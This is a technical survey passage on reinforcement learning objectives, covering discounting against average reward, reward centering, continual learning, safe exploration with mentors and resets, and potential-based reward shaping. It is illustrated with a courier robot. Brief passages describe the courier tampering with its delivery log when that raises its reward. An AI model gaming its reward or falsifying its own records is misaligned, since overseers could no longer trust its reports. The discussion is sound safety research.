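This seems to contradict the examples in which changing γ changed the best choice. Naik and colleagues give another such example, with a single decision: going left gives a reward of 1 at once, and going right gives a reward of 2 after five steps. Suppose both routes lead back to the start after five steps, so their gains are 0.2 and 0.4. With γ = 0.8, the identity gives V = 1 for left and V = 2 for right. But the discounted totals from the start alone are 1.49 for left and 1.22 for right.

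Both sets of figures are correct. The identity averages over every state on a route, including the one just before the reward of 2, whereas an agent at the start compares only the totals from there. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, also compares totals from the agent's current state: it estimates the discounted value of each action there and favours the highest. For such algorithms, the discount factor changes the problem the agent solves.

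### Agents that cannot represent every policy

Under discounting, researchers usually call a policy optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted total reward from any state. Such a policy exists if the agent can store a separate choice for every state. Most agents use a neural network or some other compact approximation, which can't represent every policy. The optimal policy may be one it can't represent, and each policy it can represent may do better than the others from some states and worse from others.

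Suppose the courier's controller can't tell hills from flat roads and has to use one speed for both. Careful travel has the higher discounted total starting from the foot of a hill, but fast travel has the higher total starting from a flat road. The usual definition of discounted learning doesn't give each policy a single score, so it doesn't determine which speed is better. Naik and colleagues say that discounted learning is "not an optimization problem" for this reason.

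This affects any guarantee of the form "the optimal policy is careful". If the agent can't represent an optimal policy, the guarantee doesn't apply to anything it can learn. Giving each state a weight solves the problem, because every policy then has one score. Naik and colleagues reject weights based on where the run starts, since the agent may never return to those states. If each state's weight is the share of time the policy being scored spends there, the identity turns the score back into average reward.

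Average reward therefore gives the agent a best policy among those it can represent, but that policy may lack properties of the best policy overall. For example, a proof that an unrestricted courier would slow down on hills does not show that the best courier limited to one speed would be slow.

### How patient the agent has to be

In the two-route example, going right is better from the start whenever 2γ⁴ is greater than 1, or γ is above about 0.84. For any such discount factor, the best route is also the one that maximises average reward. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor between some threshold and 1. Such a policy always exists in an environment with finitely many states and actions, and it also maximises average reward.

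A designer could therefore keep discounting and set γ high enough, but the threshold depends on how long actions take to have consequences. If both routes took 50 steps and the reward of 2 came at the end, the threshold would be about 0.986. With 500 steps it would be about 0.9986. Naik and colleagues relate the threshold to the environment's mixing time, which is roughly how long the effects of the starting state take to fade. In an unfamiliar environment this time is unknown, and an extremely high γ isn't a safe default because most algorithms that learn discounted values become unstable as γ approaches 1.

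A discount factor below the threshold can make the agent avoid its goal forever. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) describes an agent on a line of positions from 0 to 5. It can reach the goal in five moves, which cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or stay at 0 at a cost of 1 per move. Without discounting, going to the goal costs 15, while the cost of staying grows without limit. With γ = 0.9, going costs about 11.4 and staying costs 10, so the best discounted policy is to stay.

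*Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attributes the lack of reported successes in operations research problems without episodes to the standard discounted framework. It proposes a variant of discounting intended to produce nearly Blackwell-optimal policies.

Making an agent more patient can make it less safe. The courier leaves its log alone only if its discount factor γ is below 0.947. If its legitimate work includes a choice like the 50-step one, it needs a γ above 0.986 to choose well, so no discount factor meets both requirements. Maximising average reward would lead the courier to choose the useful long plan, but also to tamper with its log.

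### Learning the average

A result by David Blackwell from 1962 links discounted values to the gain and the bias. In an ergodic environment, a policy's discounted value from state s is

v(s) = g/(1 − γ) + b(s) + e(s)

where b(s) is the bias from that state and e(s) is an error that disappears as γ approaches 1. The first term grows without limit, so a very patient agent ranks policies by gain, and the bias decides between policies with equal gain.

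The first term is also the same for every state, so it doesn't help in choosing actions. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the trouble this term causes with a cycle of three states, A, B and C, in which the step from A to B gives a reward of 3 and the other steps give none. With γ = 0.9, the values of the states are 11.07, 8.97 and 9.96. With γ = 0.99, they are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The gap between A and B is about 2 in both cases, but with γ = 0.99 a learner whose estimates are off by 2% could miss it.

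Reward centering subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward, which removes most of the part that all the values share. In the cycle the average is 1, and the centered values at γ = 0.99 are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. Naik and colleagues tested the method on a queue where an agent accepts or rejects jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 for a limited number of servers. At γ = 0.999, ordinary Q-learning's learned values averaged about 1,434, compared with 0.51 after centering. Ordinary Q-learning performed worse as γ approached 1, while the centered version did not.

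The agent has to learn the average as it goes. The method that Naik and colleagues prefer comes from differential Q-learning, an algorithm for average reward that researchers published in 2021. With no discounting, the agent takes action A in state S, receives reward R, arrives in S′ and calculates

δ = R − R̄ + max Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)

Here Q(S, A) is its estimate of how good the action is, the maximum is over the actions a available in S′, and R̄ is its estimate of the average reward. It then adds a small multiple of δ to both Q(S, A) and R̄. A running average of rewards would be simpler, but it estimates the gain of the policy the agent follows while exploring. In one test, the policy under evaluation had a gain of 0.25, but the running average settled near 0.5 because the agent was following a different policy.

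Centering works only because the task has no end. Subtracting a constant from every reward shifts the gain of all policies by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. In an episodic task, it can change the ranking. Naik and colleagues give the example of an agent that loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal, which makes the quickest policy the best. After centering, every reward is 0 and all policies are equally good.

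Larger experiments support the method, with some qualifications. Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward in a task where a simulated humanoid walks and is reset after a fall. Three of the four algorithms they tested then did worse than random actions. With centering, the algorithms were no longer sensitive to such shifts. Over 15 tasks with simulated robots, centering improved the four algorithms' reward rates by averages of 51%, 22%, 158% and 9%. The 158% improvement was for soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that rewards some randomness in its actions, and came almost entirely from one task, a simulated swimmer. Without that task, the average is about 7%.

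### The case for keeping the discount factor

Defenders of discounting can use the identity too. If γ doesn't affect how V ranks policies, the designer can treat it as a setting of the learning algorithm, like the size of each update. Naik and colleagues do this in *Reward Centering*, where the goal is average reward but the algorithm may still discount. They suggest using a low γ to learn quickly while much is uncertain and raising it as the world becomes more predictable.

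The choice of discount factor, γ, still matters in practice. Wan and colleagues found that even with centering, performance on their larger tasks declined as γ approached 1, though much less sharply than without it. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) reports the same decline in some tasks. Algorithms built directly on average reward have become competitive, as Hisaki and Ono found with simulated walking robots, but these experiments give a designer little reason to abandon a well-tuned discount factor.

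Fixing the weights of the states in advance also answers the charge that discounting is not an optimization problem. The discounted total from a stated set of starting states is a single number by which every policy can be ranked. Naik and colleagues (2019) accept that fixed weights might be useful in some applications, but regard them as extra information that someone has to supply. A designer concerned with safety may be glad to supply it. For example, the owner of a courier robot has good reason to care especially about its first year, and average reward gives no weight to any finite period or one-off event.

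Discounting also requires fewer assumptions about the environment. With bounded rewards, discounted totals stay finite even if there are traps. *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) points out that the long-run average reward doesn't always exist. Suppose an agent earns 1 for one step, 0 for the next two, 1 for the next four, and so on in blocks that double in length. Its average so far swings between about one third and two thirds forever. A fixed policy in an environment with finitely many states can't produce this pattern, but an agent that keeps changing its policy can.

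### What average-reward proofs assume

Authors avoid such cases by adding conditions, which depend on what they want to prove. A fixed policy has the same gain from every start if it settles into one recurring set of states, as every policy does in a unichain environment. For finding the best policy, *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that authors typically assume a communicating environment instead, though a weakly communicating environment also has a single best gain.

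Proving that a learning algorithm converges usually requires further assumptions. For Q-learning with centering, Naik and colleagues assume that the agent stores a separate estimate for every action in every state, that the updates shrink at a suitable rate, and that the policy collecting the data can get from any state to any other. Such a policy keeps returning to every state, including the harmful ones. For the theorem to apply to the courier, it would have to break down and recover repeatedly.

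Osband and Van Roy use a "heaven and hell" example to show why every algorithm needs some condition of this kind. An agent chooses once between two doors, with no evidence about which is better. One door leads to a reward of 1 per step forever, and the other to 0 per step forever. Any algorithm's expected regret after T steps is at least T/2. If the task had episodes and resets, the agent would learn which door is better after one try.

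Researchers can alter a test environment to meet the conditions. Wan and colleagues widened the range of a simulated ant's leg joints so that it could right itself after flipping over. Nobody can do the same for a city where the courier might fall into a canal. The streets, the customers and the other robots also keep changing, partly in response to the courier. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) describes average reward as particularly useful when the best policy repeatedly visits the same states. If the courier's circumstances never recur, it has no stationary distribution, and the identity that made the discount factor irrelevant no longer applies.

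Even an environment that meets the conditions may be too slow for them to help. If the courier takes ten thousand years on average to recover from a breakdown, the environment may still be communicating, and the long-run average includes the recovery even though the owner will never see it.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports significant progress on finite-period guarantees for average reward, though many fundamental statistical questions remain open. In the regret bounds that Osband and Van Roy review, a measure of how easily the agent can get from one state to another plays a role similar to episode length. The designer of an episodic task knows the episode length, but in an unending task the corresponding measure is typically unknown. Some algorithms can learn without it, but the designer still can't calculate in advance how large a loss the bound permits.

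## The view that unending tasks need a different kind of guarantee

Time limits, discount factors and long-run averages are different ways to add up rewards, but the theorems that use them still concern either a policy that learning eventually finds or a learner that can recover from its mistakes. Some researchers argue that an agent in a changing world never reaches a final policy, so a theorem about the best policy doesn't describe anything people deploy. Others argue that if the world contains traps, no way of adding up rewards makes trial and error safe.

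### Agents that never settle on a policy

Suppose the courier robot can cross a river by bridge or by tunnel, and only one is open at a time. At each step, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they switch. A courier that stops learning and always takes the bridge will find it open about half the time. One that keeps learning, and takes 50 steps to notice each change, will choose the open crossing about 95% of the time.

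Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, call a problem continual if the best agents never stop learning. They start from a set of simple behaviours called a basis, such as all the possible settings of a neural network's weights. A learning rule picks one member of the basis after each new experience. An agent stops learning if, from some point on, it acts exactly like one member of the basis.

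Abel and colleagues illustrate this with ten environments that share the same states and actions but differ in their rewards and in what the actions do. The active environment had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing at each step, and the agent could not see which one it was in. Over 250 runs, Q-learning with constant-size updates earned more reward than Q-learning with updates that shrank to zero. The convergence proof for Q-learning with centering requires shrinking updates, so an assumption the proof relies on can reduce the reward an agent earns.

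By this definition, no member of the basis is optimal in a continual problem. A proof that the courier travels carefully under the best single policy therefore does not show how it behaves as it switches between policies.

The definition depends heavily on the choice of basis. If the courier's basis includes the rule "use whichever crossing was open last time", the courier can settle on that rule and the problem is no longer continual. Abel and colleagues reply that memory and computing power limit the choice of basis in practice. For safety, this dependence also suggests proving theorems about the agent together with its learning rule, since the two form a single fixed function from past experience to actions. But the designer can no longer wait for learning to finish and then inspect the result. Abel and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether an agent will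 settle.

### Judging behaviour instead of a finished policy

In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) reject four habits of reinforcement learning research. Researchers model the environment as a Markov decision process, usually one in which the agent can return to earlier states. They aim for a finished product such as an optimal policy, judge it by its expected total reward, and test it in environments with episodes. These habits reinforce one another. For example, an environment with episodes has a clear best policy, which encourages researchers to design algorithms that search for it.

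They replace the Markov decision process with a history process, in which the next observation may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent can never return to an earlier situation, because its history only gets longer. They also drop the division between training and testing, and call for test environments without resets. Average reward does not solve their problem with total reward. If the agent cannot get from every region of the environment to every other, a high average may only mean that it ended up in a good region by luck.

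Their replacement for total reward is deviation regret. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in a shorter paper with the same title, define it over T steps as

deviation regret = [(D₁ − A₁) + … + (D_T − A_T)] / T

Here Aₜ is the discounted reward the agent can expect over a fixed number of future steps, given its history at step t. Dₜ is what it could expect from the same history if it changed its policies systematically, for instance by always travelling carefully. An agent passes the test if this regret tends to zero or below for every change on a chosen list.

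The test makes almost no assumptions about the environment. Bowling and Elelimy concede that it cannot rank agents, because it judges each agent on its own history and those histories differ. They also explain that estimating Dₜ, which depends on actions the agent may not have taken, requires the agent to choose its policies with enough randomness. Random choices can be dangerous if some are irreversible.

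### How far the criticism applies

In *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that a deployed agent should keep learning if it still receives a reliable reward signal and cannot find or represent the optimal policy. One of their examples is Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers retrain it on users' reactions every 1.5 to 2 hours. The updated system showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

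At that pace the developers could release more than 4,000 versions a year. Each version is still a fixed policy while it is in service, so a guarantee about fixed policies can apply to it, but someone must establish the guarantee again for each new version. AlphaGo, which Behdin and colleagues also discuss, did not learn during its matches. The claim that theorems about final policies don't describe any deployed system is therefore too strong, although it becomes more accurate as updates become more frequent.

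A fixed policy has a safety advantage because engineers can test it at length before release, but Behdin and colleagues argue that the world changes after the tests. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a fixed policy failed as friction built up, while an agent that kept learning maintained its performance. This shows that a guarantee for a fixed policy can stop holding, but it doesn't provide a guarantee for the agent that keeps learning. For that agent, Behdin and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy in case it misbehaves. They also note that standard convergence results depend on the Markov property, and they ask researchers to work out which weaker guarantees hold without it.

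David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argue that dependence on human data limits large language models. In their 2025 chapter "Welcome to the Era of Experience", which *The Shape of the Ask* summarises, they expect the next major advance to come from systems that learn from their own experience, by trial and error and in simulation. But some errors made outside a simulation are permanent.

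### Why trial and error fails near a trap

In Osband and Van Roy's example of two doors, the agent chooses only once. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a version in which it can choose repeatedly. Opening door A earns the agent 1 and returns it to the same choice, but opening door B earns it 0 forever. In a second environment the doors are swapped, and the agent doesn't know which environment it is in.

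Let p be the probability that the agent opens door A first. Over T steps, it loses about (1 − p)T in the first environment and about pT in the second. These losses add up to T, so in one of the environments the agent loses at least about half of what it could have earned. More experience doesn't help, because the agent can't tell the doors apart until it opens one, and opening the wrong one ruins its chances. Discounting or averaging the rewards doesn't help either, for the same reason.

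Exploration adds to the danger in a long run. If the courier picks one of four actions at random on 1% of its steps, and one of them takes it into a canal, it falls in after 400 steps on average. Kosoy notes that algorithms of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) extends the point to agents that are guaranteed to become optimal in the long run across a general class of environments. Such agents have to keep trying everything. Unless the environment offers near-perfect reward forever, they eventually cause every conceivable event, including their own destruction, to either happen or become inaccessible.

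Deviation regret does not detect this problem. Like the guarantee that compares policies one horizon at a time, it starts every comparison from the state the agent has already reached, so a courier at the bottom of the canal passes the test. Deviation regret therefore suits endless learning but cannot by itself guarantee safety around traps.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) groups approaches to irreversible errors by their assumptions. Most researchers either assume the agent can recover from every error or judge it only on what it does after its errors. Some give the agent enough knowledge in advance to avoid disaster, such as a policy known to be safe. A few let the agent ask for help.

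### An advisor who never enters a trap

At each step, Kosoy's agent can either act or let an advisor act and observe what the advisor does. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must have at least a small probability of taking the best long-term action. An advisor who often chooses mediocre routes for the courier would meet both conditions if they sometimes choose the best route and never drive into a canal.

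The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. At regular intervals, it chooses one by posterior sampling and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list, and if not, it delegates to the advisor. It drops hypotheses that become improbable enough, so it gradually needs less help.

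For an agent that discounts with a horizon of h steps, Kosoy proves that total regret grows in proportion to h^(3/4) and the number of delegations in proportion to h^(1/4). Ignoring constants, a horizon of 100 million steps allows a loss of a million steps' reward, or 1%, and about 100 requests for help. Regret is measured against the best possible policy from the start of the run, so if the agent falls into a trap, the reward it loses counts as regret even if it then acts as well as it can.

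However, the regret bound also grows at least as fast as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With 100 hypotheses, this multiplies the bound by more than 1,000, so the bound gives no information until the horizon exceeds about a trillion steps. The agent may do far better than its bound, but the designer has no proof that it will. The designer must also choose the horizon in advance, because the algorithm's settings depend on it.

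### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's proof also requires a finite set of states, but a courier in a real city may never see exactly the same scene twice. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states and have the agent judge how similar they are. Their model also covers reward, whereas an earlier one, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), considered only the chance of avoiding disaster, which is the product of the chances of avoiding it at each step.

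At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent finds the nearest unfamiliar state where it had to ask its mentor for help and the mentor took that action. If this state is close enough, the agent takes the proposed action. If not, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do. It also occasionally asks at random to improve the learning algorithm.

The proof depends on what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, which means that an action the mentor chose in one state must be almost as good in a similar state, with any loss at most proportional to the distance between the states. Their example is a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the description of the states would have to place those two spots far apart.

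Plaut and colleagues measure regret by running the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting state. If the mentor chooses the good door and the agent chooses the trap, the agent is charged for every step that follows. Over a run of T steps, with states described by n numbers, both the regret and the number of questions are at most of the order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

apart from factors that depend on the problem and a logarithm in the regret. This grows more slowly than T, so the average loss and the rate of questions both tend to zero.

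They may do so very slowly. If we ignore the other factors, the agent can ask about 32,000 questions in a million steps when one number describes the state, but about 530,000 when ten numbers do. With ten numbers, it might still ask on 28% of the steps in a run of a trillion. The agent may need this many questions because the mentor's answers have to cover the whole space of states. Plaut and colleagues suggest that examples collected before deployment could reduce the need for questions.

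They do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, and obtaining one remains a major open problem. It must also be given a suitably limited class of policies that includes the mentor's.

### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that needs neither a measure of similarity nor a finite set of states. The agent assigns probabilities to a countable collection of world-models, which must include the true one. It takes the most probable models until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold β, such as 95%. It then follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward in the worst of those models.

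Such an agent would explore very little, so it has a mentor. At each step it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. If the mentor would earn more reward in that world than the agent estimates it would earn itself in the worst case, by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over if every policy would earn nothing in the worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent asking the mentor tends to zero, and that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's would from the situation the agent is in by then. They give no rate for either result.

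Their safety theorem covers the agent's whole lifetime. It applies to any event that has never happened, such as the courier driving into a canal, provided that a program can detect the event within certain limits on time and memory. For each such event, there is a second world-model that makes the same predictions as the true one until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. The agent's experience can't count against this second model unless the event occurs. An agent with a high enough β keeps considering the model, so it avoids the event or lets the mentor decide, even if nobody has told it that the event is dangerous.

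If w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the twin's probability as a fraction of w, then

P(the agent ever causes the event first) ≤ (1 − β)/(cw)

With w = 0.01 and c = 0.1, a β of 0.95 gives a bound of 50, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. A β of 0.99999 gives a bound of 1%. Having the mentor choose every action for a period could raise w before the agent takes over.

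This guarantee needs no reset, and it holds even if the environment changes with its history. In general, however, nobody can carry out the agent's calculations, and the theorem protects only against events that have never happened before. Once the courier or its mentor has driven into a canal, the theorem no longer rules out another such accident. It also applies to harmless and beneficial new events, because the agent cannot tell which ones its designer would welcome.

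The agent can improve on its mentor in familiar ways while remaining cautious about new ones. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads earns 1 and tails only 0.5. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

### Learning to undo

An agent can try to stay where it can still get back to its starting point, instead of asking before every unfamiliar step. Eysenbach and colleagues alternate between training a forward policy, which attempts the task, and a reset policy, which tries to restore the initial conditions. The reset policy also learns to estimate how well a reset would go after any action. If the estimate for the forward policy's next action is too low, the agent doesn't take that action and the reset policy takes over.

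Practice without resets had failed in the ball-in-a-cup task. Eysenbach and colleagues found that an agent learned to catch the ball when it also learned to reset the ball by itself, because it kept getting new attempts.

The method also reduced how often a person had to reset the agent manually. On a small grid with inescapable squares, raising the threshold for stopping an action from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without lengthening training. In a task where a simulated robot pushes a puck, the method reached the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. A simulated cheetah running near a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets and earned more reward than with ordinary training. But an untrained reset policy can miss a danger, and the agent treats a state as irreversible only after several failed attempts to leave it.

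*Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (Nguyen and Cheng, 2023) gives a proof for a related problem. It divides the run into K stretches of H steps, each starting where the last one ended unless a person has had to reset the agent. The algorithm works like a game between two players. One adjusts the policy to earn reward, with a penalty for resets, and the other adjusts the size of the penalty.

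Nguyen and Cheng consider environments that have a suitable linear description in d features. They show that over K stretches of H steps each, the regret and the number of resets are both at most of order √(d³H⁴K), ignoring logarithmic factors. The share of stretches that need a reset therefore tends to zero as K grows. But with 10 features and stretches of 25 steps, the bound on resets falls below the number of stretches only after about 390 million stretches.

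The proof assumes that some policy avoids resets from every starting state that arises, not just the first. Nguyen and Cheng describe an agent that makes one early mistake and is then put back, after each reset, in a state where every action leads to another reset, so the number of resets grows in proportion to the length of the run. They also assume that a person can rescue the agent from every bad state it cannot leave by itself. This covers damage to a courier that a mechanic can repair, but not an injury to a pedestrian.

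### Fallible mentors and permanent damage

Mistakes by the mentor have different effects on the three methods in which the agent asks for help. Kosoy's proof fails if the advisor has any chance of entering a trap, because the agent treats the advisor's possible actions as evidence of safety. Plaut and colleagues allow a poor mentor, but guarantee only that the agent does nearly as well as that mentor. If the mentor has a small chance of disaster at every step, those chances add up over an unending run. Cohen and Hutter's theorem doesn't rule out the mentor causing a disaster, after which the event has a precedent.

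Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor's role matters. A person choosing the actions might never cause a complicated failure, yet might not recognise the same failure developing while watching an agent. This favours mentors who act over mentors who watch and intervene. But agents tend to ask mentors about unfamiliar situations, where people are also more likely to be wrong. The proofs also assume that the situation won't change before the mentor answers, which a courier about to slide off an icy bridge can't rely on.

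In a changing world, an agent that never finishes learning may also never stop needing its mentor's help. Plaut and colleagues' bound on the agent's questions includes the size of the region of states the agent visits, raised to the power n. If the courier's changing circumstances keep taking it into new states, that region keeps growing. The bound then no longer shows that questions become rare, so a designer cannot rely on it to justify reducing the mentor's hours on schedule.

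Learned resets have a different weakness, because useful work is often irreversible too. In one test by Eysenbach and colleagues, an agent could complete its task at either of two goals but could leave only one of them afterwards. The reset policy kept the agent away from the goal it couldn't leave, as intended. Their method assumes that the agent can return from at least one of the best outcomes. If the courier's task is to hand over a parcel for good, a reset policy that requires it to get the parcel back would prevent the delivery. The designer has to exclude the parcel from what the reset must restore, which means deciding in advance which permanent changes are acceptable.

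## Whether reward shaping still leaves the best policy unchanged

If a courier robot earns reward only when it delivers a parcel, it may wander for thousands of steps before it earns anything. Designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a technique called reward shaping, but these can easily change the task. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle and rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

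Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of positions. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal at the end of the row gives 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. One step forward and one step back now give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that moves back and forth forever collects more reward than any agent that finishes.

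### A bonus that the agent pays back

The standard remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's row, the potential rises by 3 from each position to the next, and γ is 1. A step forward still adds 3 to the reward, but a step back now subtracts 3, so shuttling loses 2 per round trip, as it did before the designer added the shaping reward.

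The general proof adds up the extra reward along a run. Over n steps, with discounting, it comes to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potentials are bounded and γ is less than 1, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to nothing. With γ = 0.99 and potentials of at most 100, it is below 0.005 after a thousand steps. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run started. Shaping therefore changes every policy's total by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays as it was.

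This theorem holds without episodes. It also holds in environments with traps, since the potentials cancel along any path, including one that ends in a trap. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse: without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of bonus for transitions is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace a similar invariance result back to Porteus in 1975.

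Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cite an earlier proof that potential-based shaping is equivalent to adding Φ to the learner's initial value estimates and then training on the original reward. They also show that shaping can leave the best policy unchanged without ensuring that the learner finds it quickly. On a 25-by-25 grid, they used the true optimal values as potentials, which should be the best possible guidance. A learner whose estimates all started at 0 soon found good routes, but learners that started at −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000 steps.

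### What the last state adds

In an episode, the sum stops at a final state s_N, and the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains. It depends on which final state the agent reaches and when, so the agent's actions can change it.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with a choice between two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The starting state has a potential of 0. The second is better without shaping, but with shaping and γ = 0.9, the first has a return of 900 and the second has a return of 100 + 9 = 109, so the best policy changes. This happens for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

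Setting the potential of every final state to zero solves this. The last step then removes whatever potential the agent has built up, and the example returns to 0 against 100. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no extra reward on the last step, but this isn't enough, because the states just before the end can also have different potentials and the agent would keep the difference.

Grześ applies the same rule, setting the potential to zero, wherever a training run stops, including at an arbitrary time limit, and Müller and Kudenko agree. The rule is right for a learner that counts nothing after the run stops. But if the task continues beyond that point, a learner may estimate the value of the state where the run stopped and add it to its total. That estimate already includes the later subtraction of the state's potential, so setting the potential to zero would subtract it twice. In that case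 the state should keep its ordinary potential.

The final term is also why adding a constant to every reward, which amounts to using a constant potential, can matter when runs end.

### Unending runs judged by average reward

For an agent that maximises average reward, the designer drops the discount factor and uses the shaping reward F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Over n steps, the shaping rewards add up to Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If potentials lie between 0 and 100, this total always stays between −100 and 100. Its average per step is therefore at most 0.01 in size after 10,000 steps, and approaches zero as the run continues. Dai and Walter (2019) use this argument in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* to show that shaping leaves every policy's gain (its long-run average reward) unchanged.

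The cancellation happens within each run, so it also applies to an agent that never settles on a policy. The agent's shaped and unshaped totals differ by at most 100, whatever it does. Its regret also differs by at most 100, because the best gain is the same in both versions.

But invariance also preserves bad incentives. If tampering with the delivery log earns a higher average reward than honest reporting, adding a bounded potential won't change that. To change the agent's incentives, a designer needs a different tool, such as MONA's approval reward.

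Shaping can still make the best policy easier or harder to learn, and Dai and Walter measure how much. In their two-state example, the agent earns 0.89 per step in one state and 0.9 in the other. In either state it can stay, or try to switch with a 5% chance of success. Both actions earn the same immediate reward, so the agent can't tell from that reward alone that it should move to the better state. If the better state has a potential of 0.1 and the other a potential of 0, trying to switch earns 0.895 on average from either state. Staying still earns 0.89 in the worse state and 0.9 in the better one, so the right action in each state now has the higher immediate reward on average.

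The gain from shaping is limited. Dai and Walter measure how much reward an agent must give up to travel between two states, compared with earning the maximum at every step. The largest such loss appears in a bound on regret for a standard learning algorithm. They prove that, in a large class of environments, shaping can at most halve or double this largest loss. The proof requires the shaped rewards to stay within the original range, which a designer who doesn't know the environment may be unable to ensure.

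### A leftover discount factor

Much existing software calculates the extra reward with a γ in it. If the designer switches to an average-reward learner and forgets to remove the γ, shaping is no longer neutral. Let Φ̄ be the long-run mean of the potential under a policy. In the long run, the state the agent enters has the same mean potential as the state it leaves, so the extra reward averages

γΦ̄ − Φ̄ = −(1 − γ)Φ̄ per step

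With γ = 0.99, shaping subtracts 1 per step from the reward of a policy that keeps the agent in states with a potential of 100. Suppose the designer gives the busy city centre a potential of 100 and the depot 0, to draw the courier towards its customers. Without shaping, working in the centre earns 1.5 per step and running errands around the depot earns 1. With shaping, the centre earns 0.5 and the depot still earns 1, so the courier does better to stay around the depot.

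With discounting, the same gain and losses cancel out. The courier gets an extra 0.99 × 100 = 99 on entering the centre and then loses 1 per step, and the discounted total of those losses is also 99. In an average over an unlimited run, the one-time gain contributes nothing, but the loss of 1 per step remains.

Leaving γ out of F when the learner does discount causes the opposite error. It adds a reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step, so the courier would earn an extra 1 per step for staying in the centre. The two discount factors have to match, so if the designer raises the learner's γ over time, as Naik and colleagues suggest, the γ in F has to rise with it.

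Matching the discount factors doesn't always preserve the best policy. The 1999 theorem compares policies that start from the same state. Under the identity that links discounting to average reward, each policy's value is an average over the states it visits, and shaping lowers this average by the policy's own average potential, Φ̄. In the example, the centre has a value of 150 before shaping and 50 after, while the depot has a value of 100 both times. If a controller can't represent every policy and its designer compares the available ones by this average, potential-based shaping can change which one ranks best even though both discount factors are 0.99. Comparing policies from a fixed set of starting states avoids the problem.

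### Potentials that grow without limit

Shaping can change the best policy in an unending run if the potential is the number of jobs done so far. This number is an appealing measure of progress, but it has no upper limit, so the extra reward doesn't average out to zero. Suppose the potential rises by 5 with each parcel delivered. A careful courier delivers a parcel every ten steps and a fast one every five. After accident penalties, careful travel earns an average of 1 per step and fast travel 0.8. Shaping adds 0.5 to the first and 1 to the second, so fast travel now earns more, 1.8 per step against 1.5.

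A discounted learner can use the same potential safely. The number of parcels grows at most in proportion to time, while γⁿ shrinks exponentially, so the final term γⁿΦ(sₙ) vanishes. A potential that passed every check under discounting can therefore become a real reward when the designer changes the objective. The distance a robot has travelled is another such potential, because its increase per step is the robot's speed.

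Resetting the counter to zero each midnight would keep the potential bounded, but the drop in potential must be subtracted from the courier's reward. If the courier delivered 20 parcels during the day, it must lose 100 in reward at midnight. Software that treats midnight as the start of a new episode may skip this subtraction, which would make the bonus of 5 per parcel permanent again.

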